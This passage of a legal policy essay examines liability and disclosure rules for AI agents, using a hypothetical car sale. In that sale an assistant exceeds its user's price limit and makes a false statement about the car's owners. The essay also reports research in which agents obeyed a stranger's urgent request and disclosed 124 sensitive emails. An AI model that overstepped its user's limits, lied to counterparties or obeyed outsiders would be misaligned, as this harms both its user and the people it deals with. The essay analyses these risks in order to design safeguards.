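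Companies offering such agents would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use the access to large platforms that the Act guarantees. For violations, the FTC could remove a company from the register and seek fines, counting each affected user as a separate violation. A company certified by an independent body would be presumed to comply unless the FTC showed otherwise. Someone who ran an agent only for herself would also have to register as a provider, which seems excessive for a person selling one car.

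Ana might still not recover her $800. The draft bill requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to make their agents comply and holds them responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations, so one bad sale may not be enough for a penalty, and a penalty would not compensate her anyway. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not settle when an agent binds its user or who bears the loss from an unauthorised act.

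Enforcement would be difficult too. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) notes that nobody can yet produce reliable records of why an agent acted as it did. An agent that misreads what a user wants may therefore be hard to distinguish from one that favours the company. Goodman also thinks the draft relies heavily on the FTC's independence, which a 2026 Supreme Court decision weakened by letting the president dismiss its commissioners.

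Loyalty to Ana does not protect Ben. The false statement about a single owner could have raised the price, so an assistant that served only Ana's immediate gain might make it. The draft's ban on foreseeable harm to users might protect Ben indirectly, because the lie exposes Ana to a claim, but a separate duty of honesty towards recipients would protect him more directly. The draft's record-keeping rule has a related weakness, because it exempts records that the user has told the agent to delete, which would let Ana get rid of the evidence Ben would need.

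### Do these duties fit AI agents?

Cheong and colleagues think agency law is a poor model for AI agents. It assumes that one principal deals with one agent, but several parties shape an AI agent's behaviour: the company that trains the model, the one that hosts it, the developer that adds tools and instructions, and the user. Ana's assistant can't be loyal to her alone if other people's instructions outrank hers. Cheong and colleagues add that undivided loyalty could be dangerous, because an agent that ignored its provider's safety rules might help its user commit crimes.

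They find similar problems with the other duties. A court can judge a lawyer or a broker by professional standards, but AI agents have none, and damages would not deter the software. Agents also fail to follow their users' instructions and sometimes obey strangers. In one case they describe, agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner presented the request as urgent.

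These are good reasons not to make the assistant itself responsible, but they are weaker against the Stanford brief's proposal to make companies responsible. Warner's draft is clumsier because it imposes most of its duties on the agent and then requires the provider to ensure compliance.

If one company made the model and another made the assistant, Ana can't easily prove whose mistake produced the $8,200 acceptance. Cheong and colleagues suggest strict liability for certain kinds of harm, and presumptions against companies that control the evidence. They also think liability should fall on whoever is best placed to manage the risk, which is close to the test of cheapest precaution. The simplest rule for consumers would make the company whose name is on the product liable. That company chose the model, can test the whole assistant, and can recover money from its suppliers through its contracts.

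*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the same argument, suggests that no agency relationship arises when a tool acts under the user's name instead of its own. On that view, a developer could avoid an agent's duties by making its software write as Ana. Her protection shouldn't depend on how the assistant signs its emails, so a statute should impose the duties in both cases.

### What platforms can add

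An email service doesn't know Ana's price limit, so it can't do much to prevent a bad sale. But it can give agents separate access and record which messages they send. This was difficult with most agents in 2025. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of 30 agents published stable details that websites could use to recognise them, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

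Warner's draft would require platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers to provide an interface for users' agents on fair and non-discriminatory terms. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, agents would use this separate interface as agents instead of posing as the user. Platforms could set security standards and charge reasonable fees for heavy use. They would have to report to the FTC when they refused an agent on security grounds, and the agent's provider could appeal.

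The Stanford brief proposes letting anyone who deals with an agent check the user's identity, the company behind the agent and the limits of its authority, much as a delegation token does. Warner's draft directs a federal agency to develop standards for such credentials but doesn't require registered companies to use them, a gap the brief would close by making compliance a condition of registration.

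Neither proposal ensures that Ben learns about Ana's assistant. According to a summary by Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), agents must make their authorisation clear to websites and online service providers. The assistant might therefore identify itself to Gmail while Ben still thought Ana had written the email.

The email service could close this gap at little cost per message by adding a label such as "Sent by an AI assistant without the sender's review". But emails that an agent wrote in Gmail through Ana's own browser would not be labeled, and Ben's email program might not display the label.

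A marketplace could also help with disputes by holding Ben's deposit if Ana reported an error within a day, until they sorted it out. This only works if the marketplace handles the payment and has the staff to do it. Riedl and Desai report that eBay spent almost $20 million a year on a system against counterfeit goods, which helped it win a lawsuit brought by the jeweller Tiffany. Warner's draft includes a complaints procedure for users, platforms and agents, but does not mention the people agents write to. The draft would also create a working group on losses from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake", but only losses to businesses and the government.

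### Disclosure always, or only when it matters

A duty to disclose every use of AI would require labels even on trivial messages, such as one that moves a viewing from ten o'clock to eleven. Labels can also cost users money, as they did in the bargaining experiment with falsely labelled human players. One alternative is to require disclosure only when it would matter to the recipient.

But someone has to decide what matters, usually at the start of a conversation. Ben might first ask about the car's mileage and then, two days later, agree to pay $8,200. A notice just before the sale would come after he had relied on the assistant's answers. Ana and her assistant are also poor judges of what he needs to know, because they may gain from his ignorance.

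The European Commission's test is better because it depends on whether the user properly reviewed and sent the email. Complying with it adds one line per conversation and doesn't require anyone to guess what the recipient cares about.

The duty to disclose the principal can reasonably be narrower. A buyer's agent might ask about a car anonymously and name the buyer just before making a deal. The seller would then know whom to hold to the deal, and a buyer with good reason to stay anonymous could still look around first.

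### People who rely on AI to write

Some people would struggle without an AI writer. Someone who has lost part of her language after a stroke might use one for nearly every email. Labeling all those emails as AI-written could lead strangers to offer her less or to guess at her disability. The laws on bots would not require disclosure if her sister wrote the same emails for her.

It is better to exempt any message the user has approved, however little of it she wrote, than to exempt disabled users, who would have to prove their disability to a technology company to send ordinary emails. The user needn't read from a screen to approve a message. The assistant could say aloud, "Ben offers $8,200 and asks how many owners the car has had. Shall I accept and tell him two?" A spoken yes would show that she had decided both points.

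This doesn't help someone who finds it exhausting to review even a short summary. If a review is as bad for her as losing $20, it outweighs the $16 expected loss, so the case for automatic checks by the developer is especially strong. Her unreviewed messages would still need a label, but it shouldn't say why she uses AI. The label would reveal little about her if many other people's messages had the same one. Any prejudice against AI would still hurt her more than them, because she has less choice about using it.

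### Who should pay for the remaining mistakes

One option for mistakes that precautions don't prevent is to hold users strictly liable for whatever their assistants send. This protects Ben, who doesn't have to find out what Ana told her software, and it gives users a reason to set clear limits. But if the developer has excluded its liability in its contract with Ana, it has little financial reason to build the price check, even though it can do so more cheaply than anyone else.

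Rida describes a different approach under European law, in which the user is bound only within the authority she gave, subject to the rules on apparent authority, and the provider may be liable if the agent exceeds that authority. This works reasonably well for a shop that can check an agent's spending limit before accepting an order. But Ben can't check anything, and he would lose his bargain if the sale didn't bind Ana.

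Shared liability can protect both Ben and Ana if the law treats their claims separately. Ben keeps the car at $8,200, and Ana recovers $800 from the developer because its software broke a limit she had set. The developer should have to prove that she changed the limit or approved the price, because it holds the records. With the invented figures, compensation would cost the developer $1.60 per sale and the check $0.40, so a $2 fee could cover both.

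Ana could try to exploit this by setting a minimum of $12,000 for a car worth $9,000 and claiming $3,800 when the assistant sold it for $8,200. Her compensation should therefore be at most the car's market value minus the sale price, which is still $800.

Who pays for the false statement should depend on what Ana told the assistant. If she entered two owners and it told Ben there was one, the developer should reimburse her for what she owes him. If she ignored a clear request for the number, she should bear at least part of the loss, though the assistant should have left Ben's question unanswered instead of guessing. Developers might respond to this liability by making their assistants ask for approval of every trivial message, so that they could always blame the user. Courts should give little weight to an approval if the user was asked for dozens that day.
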